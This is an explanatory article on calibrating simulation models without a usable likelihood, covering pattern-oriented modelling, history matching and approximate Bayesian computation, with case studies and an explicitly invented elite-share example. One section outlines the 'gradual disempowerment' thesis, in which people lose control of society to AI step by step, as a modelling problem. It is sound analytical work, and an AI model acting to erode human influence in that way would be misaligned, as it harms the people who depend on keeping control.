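# Calibrating simulation models without a usable likelihood: history matching, approximate Bayesian computation and pattern-oriented modelling

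## What calibration means when the likelihood cannot be computed

Calibration means choosing values for the unknown numbers in a computer model so that the model's output agrees with observations. The model is called a simulator, and the unknown numbers are its parameters, such as the chance that one contact passes on an infection or the speed at which wages respond to a shortage of workers. Running a simulator to get from parameter values to simulated outcomes is straightforward. Calibration works backward from observed outcomes to the parameter values that could have produced them, and for many models in epidemiology, ecology and the social sciences, the standard statistical tools for doing this do not work.

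Researchers have developed several substitutes for the likelihood. Pattern-oriented modelling compares the simulator's output with multiple observed patterns at once. History matching discards parameter values whose output lies too far from the observations. Approximate Bayesian computation keeps the values whose simulated data come close to the real data and treats them as a sample from a probability distribution.

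Many modellers skip formal calibration. Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian History Matching of Complex Infectious Disease Models Using Emulation*, cite a review of 131 cancer-simulation studies, of which 87 contained any information about calibration and only 27 used a formal measure of fit. Another review found formal calibration in 18 per cent of 115 simulators of HIV transmission between men. Computing time is a large part of the reason, since most formal methods need a great many runs and each run of a complex simulator can take hours.

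### The likelihood as a sum over hidden histories

A stochastic simulator draws random numbers as it runs, so the same parameter values produce a different outcome each time. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, explain the vocabulary of the field with a thrown ball. The angle of the throw is the unknown parameter. The force never changes, and a variable tailwind and an imprecise distance reading supply the randomness. The likelihood is the probability that the simulator gives to the observed distance at a particular angle (strictly a probability density, since distance is continuous). The prior is a probability distribution over angles that expresses what the analyst believes before seeing the throw; theirs is a bell curve cut off at 0 and 90 degrees. The posterior is the distribution over angles after the measurement, and Bayes' theorem ties the three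 together:

posterior ∝ likelihood × prior

For an observed throw of 13 metres, the posterior for the launch angle has two peaks, because a low throw and a high throw can both land there while an intermediate one goes too far. An analyst who reported only the single best angle would leave out the other group of plausible angles.

Bayes' theorem helps only someone who can put a number on the likelihood. *Mining gold from implicit models to improve likelihood-free inference* (2018) illustrates the difficulty with a Galton board, a toy in which a ball drops through rows of nails and bounces left or right at each row. An observer sees only the bin where the ball ends up. With ten rows there are 1,024 possible paths, and 252 of them finish in the middle bin, so the probability of that bin is the sum of 252 path probabilities. If the nails are evenly placed, the sum collapses into the ordinary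 binomial formula and nobody has to list the paths. Most simulators offer no such shortcut. Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe (2019), in *The frontier of simulation-based inference*, write the general case as

p(x | θ) = ∫ p(x, z | θ) dz

where x is the observed data, θ the parameters and z everything random that happens inside the simulator on the way to the data. The integral runs over every possible internal history. In particle physics, z can have billions of components.

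Agent-based models almost always have this problem because of how they are built. An agent-based model simulates individual people, households or firms, each following its own rules and reacting to the others, and the modeller studies the aggregate result. Ju, Heng and Jacob (2021) describe a simple example in *Sequential Monte Carlo algorithms for agent-based models of disease transmission*. Each of N people is either susceptible or infected. At each time step, a susceptible person catches the disease with a probability proportional to the share of people already infected, and an infected person recovers with a fixed probability. The data are the health authority's counts, which include only a fraction of the infections. Computing their likelihood by brute force means adding up the probabilities of every assignment of "susceptible" and "infected" to individuals that could lie behind those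 counts. There are 2^N assignments at each time step, or about 10^301 for 1,000 people, and a full history contains one assignment for every time step.

This plain version can be simplified if everyone is interchangeable and equally likely to meet everyone else. Only the number of infected people then matters, so the 2^N assignments reduce to N + 1 possible counts. This reduction fails when people have different risks or are connected through a network of particular friends and workplaces, and those features are usually the reason for choosing an agent-based model.

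"Intractable" therefore describes a model's structure and the algorithms available, and it is a matter of degree. For a single time step with people who all differ, Ju and colleagues find an exact method whose computing time grows only with N², and for longer histories they design improved sampling algorithms that estimate the likelihood. Tractability also varies in the tuberculosis model that Lintusaari, Gutmann and colleagues (2016) use as their running example in *Fundamentals and Recent Developments in Approximate Bayesian Computation*. The model's output is a list of how many patients share each genetic strain. Researchers can calculate the exact posterior for a small outbreak if they observe every case and nobody recovers or dies. The calculation becomes harder if patients recover, because the outbreak can then return to states it has already passed through, and as the outbreak grows,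 the number of transmission trees that yield the same list becomes too large to sum over.

Every run of a simulator is a sample from its likelihood, even when the value of that likelihood cannot be computed. Over many runs at one parameter value, the proportion that land near the observed data approximates the likelihood there. Approximate Bayesian computation relies on this approximation. Cranmer and colleagues consider the common label "likelihood-free inference" a bit of a misnomer because the likelihood exists and the methods mostly try to estimate it.

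### Scarce data is a separate problem

Even if the likelihood could be computed exactly, the data might constrain the parameters only weakly. *Small increases in agent-based model complexity can result in large increases...* (Srikrishnan and Keller, 2018) isolates this problem with a model of households abandoning their homes on a flood plain. The chance that a household leaves depends on how often it has flooded in the past ten years and on the share of neighbouring plots that are empty. The model has four parameters and a likelihood that can be written down. Srikrishnan and Keller generated artificial data from the model itself, so they knew the true parameter values and knew that the model was correct, which is more than anyone can know in a real calibration.

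With 25 houses, even 50 years of records failed to constrain the four parameters. With 100 houses over 50 years, the record of each house was informative, but yearly totals of empty houses left the estimate of flood sensitivity close to the prior. Sensitivity to floods and sensitivity to neighbours had a posterior correlation of −0.66, because a population that reacts weakly to floods and strongly to empty houses next door can produce much the same data as one that does the reverse. A set of quite different parameter values that fit the same data equally well is called a ridge. *Calibrating Agent-Based Models using Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (McCulloch, Ge and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as prevalent in agent-based models because they have so many parameters.

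Resolving a ridge requires different data or prior knowledge from another source, and more computing power does not help. Srikrishnan and Keller found that observing more houses generally helped more than observing the same houses for longer. This is a problem for calibrating against history, where the data are usually a long record of a few societies.

### Measurement error, randomness and model discrepancy

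Even at its best parameter values a simulator will not reproduce the observations exactly, and a calibration has to allow for the mismatch. Andrianakis and colleagues write the relation as a sum:

observation = average simulator output at the best parameter values + run-to-run variation + model discrepancy + measurement error

They treat the three error terms as independent, so their variances add. Errors with standard deviations of 0.0012 and 0.0016, for example, combine to 0.0020 and not to 0.0028. (An emulator, a fast statistical stand-in for a slow simulator, brings an uncertainty of its own.)

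Measurement error arises when data are collected or reconstructed, as when cases are miscounted or wages are estimated from patchy account books, and better records reduce it. Run-to-run variation comes from the simulator's random draws, and real events also vary by chance. In *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching*, O'Gara, Kerr and colleagues (2025) worked with Covasim, a COVID-19 simulator in which 225,000 agents represented the 2.25 million residents of the Seattle area. They point out that the real epidemic was itself one random realisation of an underlying process. Good parameter values can therefore produce individual runs that miss the data. More runs give better estimates of the average and spread of the results, but they do not reduce the spread.

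Model discrepancy is the gap between the simulator at its best parameter values and the real system. It exists because every simulator leaves things out, and neither better records nor more runs will reduce it. Andrianakis and colleagues warn that if discrepancy is ignored, the posterior can concentrate tightly on the wrong values, and a model tuned to match the past closely may predict the future badly. Discrepancy cannot be observed directly, and McCulloch and colleagues note that it is hard to distinguish from uncertainty about the parameters, since a wrong parameter value and a missing mechanism can have the same effect on the output.

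O'Gara and colleagues set both the discrepancy and the measurement error to zero. Earlier work had found many Covasim runs that fitted the data, and they expected the parameter for how readily people with symptoms take a test to absorb any under-reporting of cases. Setting both terms to zero may be reasonable for matching one city's epidemic, but the testing parameter then combines testing behaviour with reporting failures, so its value should not be used as an estimate of testing behaviour in another city. A discrepancy of zero would be very hard to defend for a model of a whole society over decades.

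### Gradual disempowerment and its unmeasured links

Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that people could lose influence over their own societies step by step, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that these systems serve human interests tolerably well today partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A state that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content, and that reason weakens if the state can live on taxes from AI profits instead. Competition pushes firms and governments to replace people anyway, since those that hold back lose ground. The losses then reinforce each other. Companies that grow rich on automation,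 for example, can use the money to shape policy and public opinion, which helps them automate further. In the end, on this account, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and the loss is effectively irreversible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the same process as a build-up of local and often rational decisions to delegate.

To turn this argument into a simulator, someone has to put numbers on the links. A coupling strength is a parameter saying how much a change in one part of society moves another. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026), which models a related feedback loop, has equations of this kind:

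dQ/dt = cH − dA + r

Here Q is the quality of society's shared data, H is human cognitive capacity, A grows with people's reliance on AI and with the AI's capability, and r is outside help such as curation. The couplings are c and d. Their signs are easy to argue for, but their sizes are harder, and the result depends on the sizes.

For gradual disempowerment, we have no direct data on either the cause or the effect in the central couplings. The cause, society's reliance on human labour, has barely varied. Kulveit and colleagues remark that its importance is hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence", and by their figures labour's share of US national income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. We cannot learn from that record what would follow if the share fell to 10 per cent. They also concede that many societal systems have no external reference point for measuring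 the effect, which is how well those systems serve people. Some of the indicators they would like, such as AI's share of GDP, are still proposals. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from episodes in which some group's labour lost its value, or some state stopped needing its citizens' taxes.

Part of the dispute concerns the model's structure rather than its coupling strengths. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that the gradual accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If that assumption is wrong, no choice of coupling strengths will correct the error.

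### A two-parameter example with invented data

A much smaller coupling can show how the methods work. It is a simplified piece of the theory of political instability in Turchin's *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability* (2013), and it links wages to the size of a society's elite. Let w be the relative wage, which Turchin defines as the wage scaled by GDP per head. Each year the share of elites in the population changes by

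m(w₀ − w)/w

The parameters w₀ and m are unknown. The share stays constant when the relative wage equals w₀. When wages are lower, employers and owners prosper, more people enter the elite than leave it, and the share rises; when wages are higher, the share falls. The coupling strength m is positive and sets how strongly the share responds.

The data below are invented. They describe two 20-year episodes, in each of which the relative wage stayed constant.

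| Episode (invented data) | Relative wage w | Observed change in elite share | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wages, 20 years | 0.8 | +0.010 | 0.002 |
| High wages, 20 years | 1.25 | −0.004 | 0.002 |

A change of 0.010 is one percentage point, for instance from 2 to 3 per cent of the population. The standard deviation covers measurement error, randomness and model discrepancy together.

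Because w is constant within an episode, the yearly change is constant too, and the predicted total is 20 times the yearly figure:

- low wages: 20 × m(w₀ − 0.8)/0.8 = 25m(w₀ − 0.8)
- high wages: 20 × m(w₀ − 1.25)/1.25 = 16m(w₀ − 1.25)

These two expressions are the whole simulator. If the errors follow a normal distribution, its likelihood is easy to compute, so anyone can check the answer from an approximate method against the exact one. But the shortage of data is real. Taken alone, the low-wage episode requires only that m(w₀ − 0.8) be close to 0.0004. Three pairs that satisfy this exactly are m = 0.001 with w₀ = 1.2, m = 0.002 with w₀ = 1.0, and m = 0.004 with w₀ = 0.9. All three lie on one ridge, although the strongest coupling is four times the weakest. Their predictions differ in the high-wage episode, where they give falls of 0.0008, 0.008 and 0.0224 respectively, against an observed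 fall of 0.004.

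## Choosing several patterns at different scales

Ecologists developed pattern-oriented modelling, which requires a simulator to reproduce several different observations at once. *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) presented it as a general strategy for studying systems of many interacting agents, such as ecosystems, financial markets and cities. A pattern is any characteristic and clearly identifiable structure in the real system or in data about it. Examples include a vole population that peaks every four years and the ratio of males to females in July.

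The patterns should come from different scales and levels, for example the daily movements of individuals, the age structure of the population and its spread over a landscape. A modeller can often tune a rule for individual behaviour until the model matches the observed population total, but the same tuning is much less likely to also reproduce the observed movements and age structure.

Topping, Dalkvist and Grimm (2012), in *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model*, describe how to calibrate with patterns. In outline, the modeller has to:

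1. choose the patterns and state a criterion for matching each one, usually a range that the simulated value must fall within;
2. choose the parameters to calibrate, which are the most uncertain ones and those that affect the output most;
3. draw a large number of complete parameter sets, varying all the parameters together;
4. run the simulator for each set, measuring its output the way field researchers measured the real system;
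5. discard every set that fails any criterion, and use all the survivors for prediction.

The third step matters because of ridges. In the elite-share example, raising m from 0.002 to 0.004 while holding w₀ at 1.0 doubles the predicted rise in the low-wage episode to 0.020, which makes m look well determined. But also lowering w₀ to 0.9 restores the exact fit, and an analyst who varies one parameter at a time would miss this.

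### How a second pattern breaks a ridge

Suppose a prediction passes if it lies within three total standard deviations (0.006) of the observed change. The predicted change must then lie between 0.004 and 0.016 for the low-wage episode, and between −0.010 and 0.002 for the high-wage episode. Suppose also that the model is meant to forecast a new 20-year episode in which the relative wage falls to 0.5. The forecast is 20 × m(w₀ − 0.5)/0.5, or 40m(w₀ − 0.5).

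| m | w₀ | Low wages | High wages | Forecast at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1.0 | +0.010 (pass) | −0.0080 (pass) | +0.040 |
| 0.0005 | 1.6 | +0.010 (pass) | +0.0028 (fail) | +0.022 |
| 0.004 | 0.9 | +0.010 (pass) | −0.0224 (fail) | +0.064 |

All three pairs fit the low-wage episode perfectly, yet the highest forecast is almost three times the lowest. The high-wage episode rules out the second and third pairs.

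Many other pairs also pass both tests. Across all the passing pairs, m ranges from about 0.00008 to 0.0028 and the forecast from 0.007 to 0.059. The forecast range is still wide, but the low-wage episode alone gives a lower limit of 0.006 and no upper limit. The second pattern therefore rules out the very strong couplings but few of the weak ones.

### Weak patterns and patterns that share a cause

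In *From theory to practice in pattern-oriented modelling*, Gallagher, Chudzinska and colleagues (2021) distinguish strong patterns, which point clearly to a particular process and are usually quantitative, from weak ones, which are often qualitative and which many different models could reproduce. They argue that several weak patterns together can be at least as informative as a single strong one.

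In the elite-share example, two crude facts can locate w₀ better than one precise series. Suppose historians knew only that the elite share rose when wages were low and fell when wages were high. The rise requires w₀ to be above 0.8, and the fall requires it to be below 1.25. Even a perfect measurement of the low-wage episode could not provide that upper limit, because a smaller m can always compensate for a larger w₀.

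However, the two directions provide no information about the coupling strength m. With w₀ = 0.9, the model gets both directions right at m = 0.004, and it would also do so at a value a hundred times as large. Estimating a coupling strength requires at least one pattern that includes a magnitude.

Adding patterns also helps little if they all arise under similar conditions. If the elite share rose by 0.013 in a second low-wage episode, at w = 0.75, all three pairs in the table would pass, because they predict rises of 0.013, 0.011 and 0.016. The new episode would constrain nearly the same combination of m and w₀ as the first.

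Topping and colleagues nevertheless argue that patterns should not be fully independent. If each pattern depended on its own parameter, a modeller could adjust the parameters one by one and get an excellent fit that would not improve confidence in the model. The best patterns depend on the same parameters in different proportions, as the low-wage and high-wage episodes do.

A study of lynx illustrates how much several fairly loose patterns can achieve together. *Patterns for parameters in simulation models* (Kramer-Schadt, Revilla and colleagues, 2007) describes a model of young lynx dispersing across Germany, built to assess how road deaths affect the links between patches of habitat. The researchers needed to know how lynx move within a day, but their tracking data gave only day-to-day positions. They simulated each tracked lynx from its real starting point for as long as it had dispersed,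 using four movement rules, and compared the results with four patterns. The table gives the percentage of parameter sets that passed.

| Movement rule | Parameter sets | Habitat use | Maximum distance | Stayed in known area | Daily distances | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 70 | 0 | 59 | 3 | 26 | 0 |
| Random walk that tends to keep its direction | 700 | 0 | 60 | 4 | 25 | 0 |
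| Prefers suitable habitat | 840 | 76 | 45 | 58 | 26 | 11 |
| Prefers suitable habitat and tends to keep its direction | 8,400 | 86 | 56 | 46 | 37 | 18 |

Maximum distance alone would have been useless for choosing a rule, because a pure random walk matched it slightly more often than the most elaborate rule did. Habitat use alone eliminated both random walks. Combining the patterns helped more with narrowing the parameters than with choosing a rule. Under the last rule, 86 per cent of the parameter sets matched habitat use, but only 18 per cent matched all the patterns.

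The patterns also overlapped, so together they carried less information than four independent tests would have. If the tests had been independent, about 8 per cent of those sets would have passed all four. The 1,535 sets that survived under the last rule all remain possible, and Kramer-Schadt and colleagues accept that their data cannot narrow them further.

### The field vole model

Topping and colleagues applied the method to an existing, much larger simulator. Their model simulates individual field voles as they claim territories, mate, disperse and die in a landscape mapped at one-metre resolution. Simulated farmers sow and harvest crops there according to the weather. Researchers had used the model for years, partly to assess pesticides, but had never put it through a formal set of tests. The team calibrated 17 parameters against four sets of patterns.

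| Patterns | Criterion | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Sex ratios, female density and age structure in southern Finland, 1968 | Sex ratios in spring and July, and density, within 2%; smallest possible error in age structure | Sex ratios off by 2.1% and 1.3%; density off by 0.4% |
| 22 densities from various habitats and seasons | Average deviation below about 0.5 on a natural-log scale | Average deviation 0.4 |
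| Movements of trapped voles in southern Sweden | Under 2% of adults move more than two home ranges; average distances within the observed spread; long and short moves by young voles in roughly the observed proportions | Judged a pass |
| Multi-year population cycles | Stable five-year cycles, less stable cycles and irregular fluctuations, depending on predators and landscape | Stable cycles and irregular fluctuations reproduced |

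A single run took between 30 minutes and 12 hours, and chance variation meant that each parameter set needed at least ten runs, so the team could not test sets drawn from the entire parameter space. They fitted the Finnish data first, changing parameters in turn and then estimating which combination of changes would improve the fit. They added the other data sets one at a time, rechecking the earlier fits and gradually relaxing the required precision. The whole exercise took about 48,000 runs.

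The first version of the model represented the Finnish site as a block of good habitat surrounded by land that voles could cross but not settle in. It matched the Finnish age structure very well, but the same parameter values gave "completely unacceptable" densities in a Danish landscape. The main cause was an incorrect death rate for dispersing voles, which the simplified map had allowed. The Finnish data alone would not have revealed the error.

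They responded by rebuilding the map of the Finnish island from Google Earth images and descriptions of tourist routes, guessing at the farming of 1968, and starting again. They also changed the model's rules:

- An older male could now evict a younger one only if he was at least 30 days older.
- Each dispersal carried a 5.5 per cent risk of death, and this replaced an earlier rule about starvation.
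- Crowding had no effect until a territory held four voles.
- Habitat quality now varied with the share of fresh green growth.

Matching all the patterns at once made the fit to age structure worse. For males, the error rose from 0.088 in the best fit to the Finnish data to 0.298 in the final version, and for females from 0.075 to 0.121.

Some mismatches remained. The final model puts too many voles in unmanaged grassland, because it treats all such grassland as if it were as good as the Finnish site. It has no droughts, which can reduce vole numbers sharply. The Finnish population also declined in late summer, unlike most of the others, and the team could not determine whether predators, disease or the weather was responsible.

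After calibration, the predicted densities in the best habitats often doubled, while several assessments of toxic chemicals changed little. But the study produced one set of parameter values rather than several acceptable sets, and Topping and colleagues acknowledge that quite different values might fit as well. The results show that the model can reproduce these patterns together, but how tightly the patterns constrain the 17 parameters remains unknown.

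### When no parameter values pass

If no parameter set reproduces all the patterns, the model may lack a mechanism. Magliocca, Brown and Ellis (2014) provide a social-science example in *Cross-Site Comparison of Land-Use Decision-Making and Its Consequences across Land Systems*, which simulates farming at six sites in China, Laos and the United States. Each agent represents the households on one square kilometre and divides their labour between growing food to eat, growing crops to sell and working for wages. In *Using Pattern-oriented Modeling (POM) to Cope with Uncertainty...*, Magliocca and Ellis (2013) had already found at a single site that selecting parameter values by how well they matched several targets together led to more realistic land use.

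The unknown parameters determine how market access affects costs and prices. For each site, Magliocca and colleagues ran the model 1,560 times under different assumptions about markets and population. In each run, a search algorithm looked for parameter values that met three criteria at once, all based on studies of how smallholders behave. The researchers measured market influence on a scale from 0 to 1. The search succeeded in at least half the runs when market influence was below 0.7 and consistently failed when it was higher. Market influence at the two American sites averages 0.86 and 0.87.

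Magliocca and colleagues attribute the failure to how their agents decide: the agents try to minimise work and risk, whereas commercial farmers maximise profit and replace labour with machines. This is plausible, but another possible reason is that the criteria describe smallholders, and perhaps a maize farm in Kentucky should not meet them. Grimm, Berger and colleagues (2024) discuss the general difficulty in *Theory for and from agent-based modelling*. A simulation tests a theory of behaviour only together with many other assumptions, so a failure shows that something is wrong but not what. In this case the failure began where machines replace labour, and a model of gradual disempowerment would have to extrapolate across the same kind of change.

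A model can also match a pattern for the wrong reason. At the Kentucky site and one of the Chinese sites, the simulated frequency of cropping followed the expected relation with population density, but only because the simulated people produced different things from the real ones. Checking a second output, the actual use of the land, exposed the problem.

### Patterns picked after the fact and arbitrary pass marks

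Few modellers explicitly use pattern-oriented modelling. Gallagher and colleagues searched a database of publications in June 2020 and found that the number of papers mentioning it had not increased meaningfully in a decade, although agent-based models had multiplied. The search would have missed anyone who used the method without naming it. Practice is also often loose, with many modellers judging the fit of a simulated time series only by eye.

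One objection to this looseness is that modellers who already know what the model can do may select the patterns it reproduces, ignore the others, and keep rewriting the rules until the model reproduces every pattern they selected. The vole study is open to this criticism because the team redrew a map and changed several rules after seeing the first results. The new map is surely closer to the real site, as they argue, but they admit that its details are probably inaccurate and that they cannot quantify the resulting uncertainty.

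Modellers usually keep some patterns out of the fitting and use them to test the model. Gallagher and colleagues cite an elephant model whose developers fitted 11 parameters to one population and then tested the model on other family groups. Topping and colleagues instead left territory sizes and ages at first breeding free during fitting, then compared the fitted values with published field estimates. The values fell within or near the published ranges, but this was a mild test. The smallest and largest permitted radii of a female's territory were also both fitted at 8 metres, which left no variation.

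Holding patterns back works less well for models of historical events, because the modeller usually knows how every episode ended and may have built the model with those endings in mind. A partial remedy is to write down the patterns and criteria before the first run and to report every pattern considered, including those the model failed to reproduce.

Critics can also question the pass marks. Topping and colleagues call their limit for the 22 densities "arbitrary". The final average deviation of 0.4 means that simulated densities were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, which may be good enough for comparing habitats but too crude for setting a safe dose of pesticide. Topping and colleagues also accepted a sex ratio that was 2.1 per cent off, although the stated limit was 2 per cent. In the Swedish comparison, males' longest movements averaged 41.9 metres in the model and 28.6 in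 the field, which passed because the criterion allowed a difference of 19 metres either way.

Gallagher and colleagues answer that criteria must be somewhat generous because observations contain errors, and a very narrow criterion rejects good models for failing to reproduce noise. This is a good reason to have a band, but it does not determine how wide the band should be, and the width can change the result. In the elite-share example, the pair m = 0.0005 and w₀ = 1.6 misses the high-wage observation by 0.0068, so it fails with a band of ±0.006 but would pass with ±0.007.

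A modeller can at least report how much the choice of band affects the forecasts. Narrowing the band from ±0.006 to ±0.004 shrinks the range of forecasts from 0.007–0.059 to 0.016–0.051. All the forecasts show a rise with either band, but they all exceed one percentage point only with the narrower one. History matching makes the choice less arbitrary by using implausibility, which divides each miss by the combined standard deviation of all the recognised errors.

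## Ruling out parameter values by history matching

The parameter values that history matching does not discard form the not-ruled-out region, which some papers call NROY ("not ruled out yet") and others call the non-implausible region. A value may remain in this region only because there is too little information to discard it, and history matching does not rank the remaining values or assign them probabilities.

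### From oil reservoirs to galaxies

The name "history matching" comes from the oil industry. Engineers simulate a reservoir and adjust the rock's properties until the simulator reproduces the recorded production and pressure at the wells. *Bayes Linear Uncertainty Analysis for Oil Reservoirs Based on Multiscale Computer Experiments* (Cumming and Goldstein, 2010) describes one case, the Gullfaks field in the North Sea. Its simulator has six uncertain parameters, including the porosity of the rock, and a run takes 1.5 to 3 hours. Reservoir engineers often stop after finding a few matches, or even one, although other values on the same ridge might give a different forecast.

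In 1996 and 1997 Craig, Goldstein and colleagues developed a statistical version of history matching for petroleum reservoirs. It measures how implausible each parameter value is, using an emulator for values at which the simulator has not been run. *Galaxy Formation* (Vernon, Goldstein and Bower, 2010) applied this version to cosmology, with the goal of finding all the acceptable matches. Others have since used it in climate science, epidemiology and, in *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching* (2026), particle physics. Petroleum engineers still use the term "history matching" more loosely. In *Physics-Constrained Soft Actor-Critic for Simulator-in-the-Loop Petroleum Reservoir History Matching* (2026), for example, it means training an algorithm to propose parameter values that agree well with production data.

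### Implausibility and the cutoff of 3

For a single target, the implausibility of a parameter value θ is

I(θ) = |z − E[f(θ)]| / √(V_emulator(θ) + V_discrepancy + V_measurement)

Here z is the observed value, f(θ) is the simulator's output, E[f(θ)] is the emulator's prediction of that output, and each V is a variance. To build the denominator, Vernon and colleagues start with the variance of the model discrepancy, which would be the only source of mismatch if the true state of the real system were known and the simulator could be run at θ. They add the measurement variance because observations contain errors, and the emulator's variance because the simulator has not been run at most values of θ. The emulator's variance is largest far from any completed run. For simulators that draw random numbers, Andrianakis and colleagues add a fourth variance for the differences between runs.

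A high implausibility means the output would probably miss the target even after allowing for all these errors. A low one can mean that the prediction is close to the target or that the uncertainty is large.

The usual cutoff is 3, based on Pukelsheim's three-sigma rule, a theorem that any continuous distribution with a single peak has at least 95 per cent of its probability within three standard deviations of its mean. At the best parameter values, the mismatch consists only of the recognised errors, so its standard deviation is the denominator of the formula. A cutoff of 3 therefore discards the best values at most 5 per cent of the time, however skewed the errors are. If the errors are normally distributed, the figure is 0.3 per cent. Both figures depend on the variances being correct.

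### Implausibilities in the elite-share example

The elite-share simulator consists of two formulas, so it needs no emulator and the emulator variance is zero. The standard deviation of 0.002 covers the other errors. With m = 0.1 and w₀ = 1.0, the predicted rise in the low-wage episode is 25 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5. The observed rise is 0.010, so the implausibility is (0.5 − 0.010) / 0.002 = 245.

| m | w₀ | Low wages | High wages | Larger of the two | Larger of the two, with standard deviation 0.004 |
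|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 245 | 198 | 245 | 122.5 |
| 0.002 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.0005 | 1.6 | 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.004 | 0.9 | 0 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| 0 (no coupling) | any | 5.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

With a standard deviation of 0.002, a cutoff of 3 gives a band of ±0.006, which rules out every pair in the table except the second. Anyone who thinks this band is too wide or too narrow now has to say which of the stated errors is wrong.

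The first pair can be ruled out on any reasonable view of the errors, because its implausibility would still be 4.9 if the standard deviation were fifty times as large. The case against the third pair is much less secure. Suppose a historian argues that the model leaves out wars and inheritance rules, and the modeller responds by adding further discrepancy with a standard deviation of about 0.0035. The total standard deviation doubles to 0.004, the implausibility falls from 3.4 to 1.7, and the pair is no longer ruled out.

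The last row matters more, because the data rule out wages having no effect on the elite share only with the smaller standard deviation. Whether these two episodes provide evidence of any coupling therefore depends on the discrepancy term.

### Combining several targets

Most simulators have many targets, and each gives its own implausibility. The simplest rule is to discard a parameter value if its maximum implausibility across the targets exceeds the cutoff. This is strict, because the 95 per cent guarantee applies to each target separately. With 18 targets and independent normal errors, the best parameter values would exceed the cutoff on at least one target about 5 per cent of the time. They could do so much more often if the errors are not normal.

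A single inaccurate emulator can also distort the maximum. Vernon and colleagues used the second- and third-highest implausibilities in their first wave so that one bad score could not eliminate a value. *Investigating Complex HPV Dynamics Using Emulation and History Matching* (2024), which calibrates a model of human papillomavirus, similarly requires the second-highest implausibility to be at most 3 in the early waves and the highest to be at most 3 later. Using the second-highest score works with many targets but is too lenient with two. In the elite-share example, the second-highest score of every pair on the low-wage ridge is zero, so the rule would keep the entire ridge.

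A multivariate measure combines all the mismatches into one number, so several moderate mismatches can together rule out parameter values that pass every individual test. If the errors are uncorrelated, the measure is the sum of the squared implausibilities, and the modeller compares it with a high percentile of the chi-squared distribution. The pair m = 0.0026 and w₀ = 1.03 has implausibilities of 2.5 and 2.6, so it passes each test separately. But the squares add up to about 12.8, which is above the 99.5th percentile for two targets (10.6), so the multivariate test rejects it.

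If the errors are correlated, the multivariate measure can also take account of shape. A simulated epidemic that is slightly too large at every date has roughly the right shape, while one that is too large, then too small, then too large again does not. The maximum may score the two equally. *Alternatives*, a guide in the mogp-emulator software manual, points out that the multivariate measure can favour the right shape, but only if the modeller carefully specifies how the discrepancies at different points are related.

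### Searching in waves

A slow simulator with 20 parameters cannot be explored in one pass, so history matching proceeds in waves. In each wave the modeller has to:

1. choose parameter sets spread evenly over the region that has not yet been ruled out, and run the simulator at each;
2. fit an emulator to those runs, and check it against runs that it has not seen;
3. use the emulator to calculate the implausibility of a very large number of other parameter sets;
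4. discard those above the cutoff and start the next wave in what remains.

The first emulator has to cover the whole parameter space and is usually crude, but it is good enough to discard values like the pair that scored 245. Later emulators are more accurate because the runs are packed more densely into a smaller region, where the output usually varies more smoothly. Once the dominant parameters have narrow ranges, the effects of the others are also easier to see. An early wave need not use all the targets, because missing one is enough to discard a value.

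The modeller can stop when the emulator's variance is small compared with the other variances, since further runs would then change little. The modeller can also stop when enough runs match the data, no parameter values remain, or the computing budget has run out. *Emulation and History Matching using the hmer Package* (2022) describes an R package that implements the procedure.

The galaxy study shows why a single pass is often not enough. Its simulator, Galform, follows about a million galaxies from the beginning of the universe to the present and has 17 parameters. The main targets are curves showing the number of galaxies at each brightness, in blue and in infrared light. Each parameter set needed 40 blocks of simulated space, and each block takes about half an hour to run. Vernon and colleagues completed 993 parameter sets in the first wave, and none gave an acceptable match. They used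 these runs to train emulators for seven points on the curves, and with the emulators they ruled out much of the parameter space. After four waves, a fifth set of runs produced many good matches.

### HIV in Uganda

Andrianakis and colleagues applied history matching to Mukwano, which simulates individuals who are born, form and end sexual partnerships, infect each other with HIV and die. The team varied 22 parameters, such as the proportion of men in a high-activity group and the chance of transmission per sex act. The 18 targets came from a long-running study of 25 villages in south-west Uganda and included HIV prevalence among men and women in 1992, 2001 and 2007, population sizes, and the percentages of people with one or several partners.

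A single run took between 10 minutes and 3 hours. For the first wave, the team ran 220 parameter sets, 100 times each, to train the emulators. Emulators for two targets, male and female prevalence in 2007, failed their checks, so the team left those targets out until later waves. Calculating the first wave's implausibilities took less than five minutes on a cluster of 240 computers. The team estimated that calculating them with the simulator would have taken about 1,000 years.

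In the first wave, the simulated epidemics missed the prevalence targets entirely. After nine waves, the surviving region was about 10⁻¹¹ of the original parameter space. The team then ran 500 more simulations with parameter sets from this region and estimated that a surviving set had a 65 per cent chance of fitting all 18 targets.

The shrinkage looks more dramatic than it is because the space has 22 dimensions. Cutting each parameter's range to just under a third would reduce the volume by the same factor. In fact the data narrowed some parameters a great deal and others hardly at all. When the team later estimated an approximate posterior, it was flat across the permitted range for 9 of the 22 parameters.

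The surviving values also showed a trade-off between the proportion of men in the high-activity group and the rate at which those men form partnerships from about 2000 onwards. The larger the group, the lower the rate must be to match the number of new partnerships in 2008. Reporting only the best-fitting parameter set would have hidden this relationship. Andrianakis and colleagues advise running forecasts across the whole surviving region and asking whether the spread of results would change the decision.

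### Guessing the discrepancy

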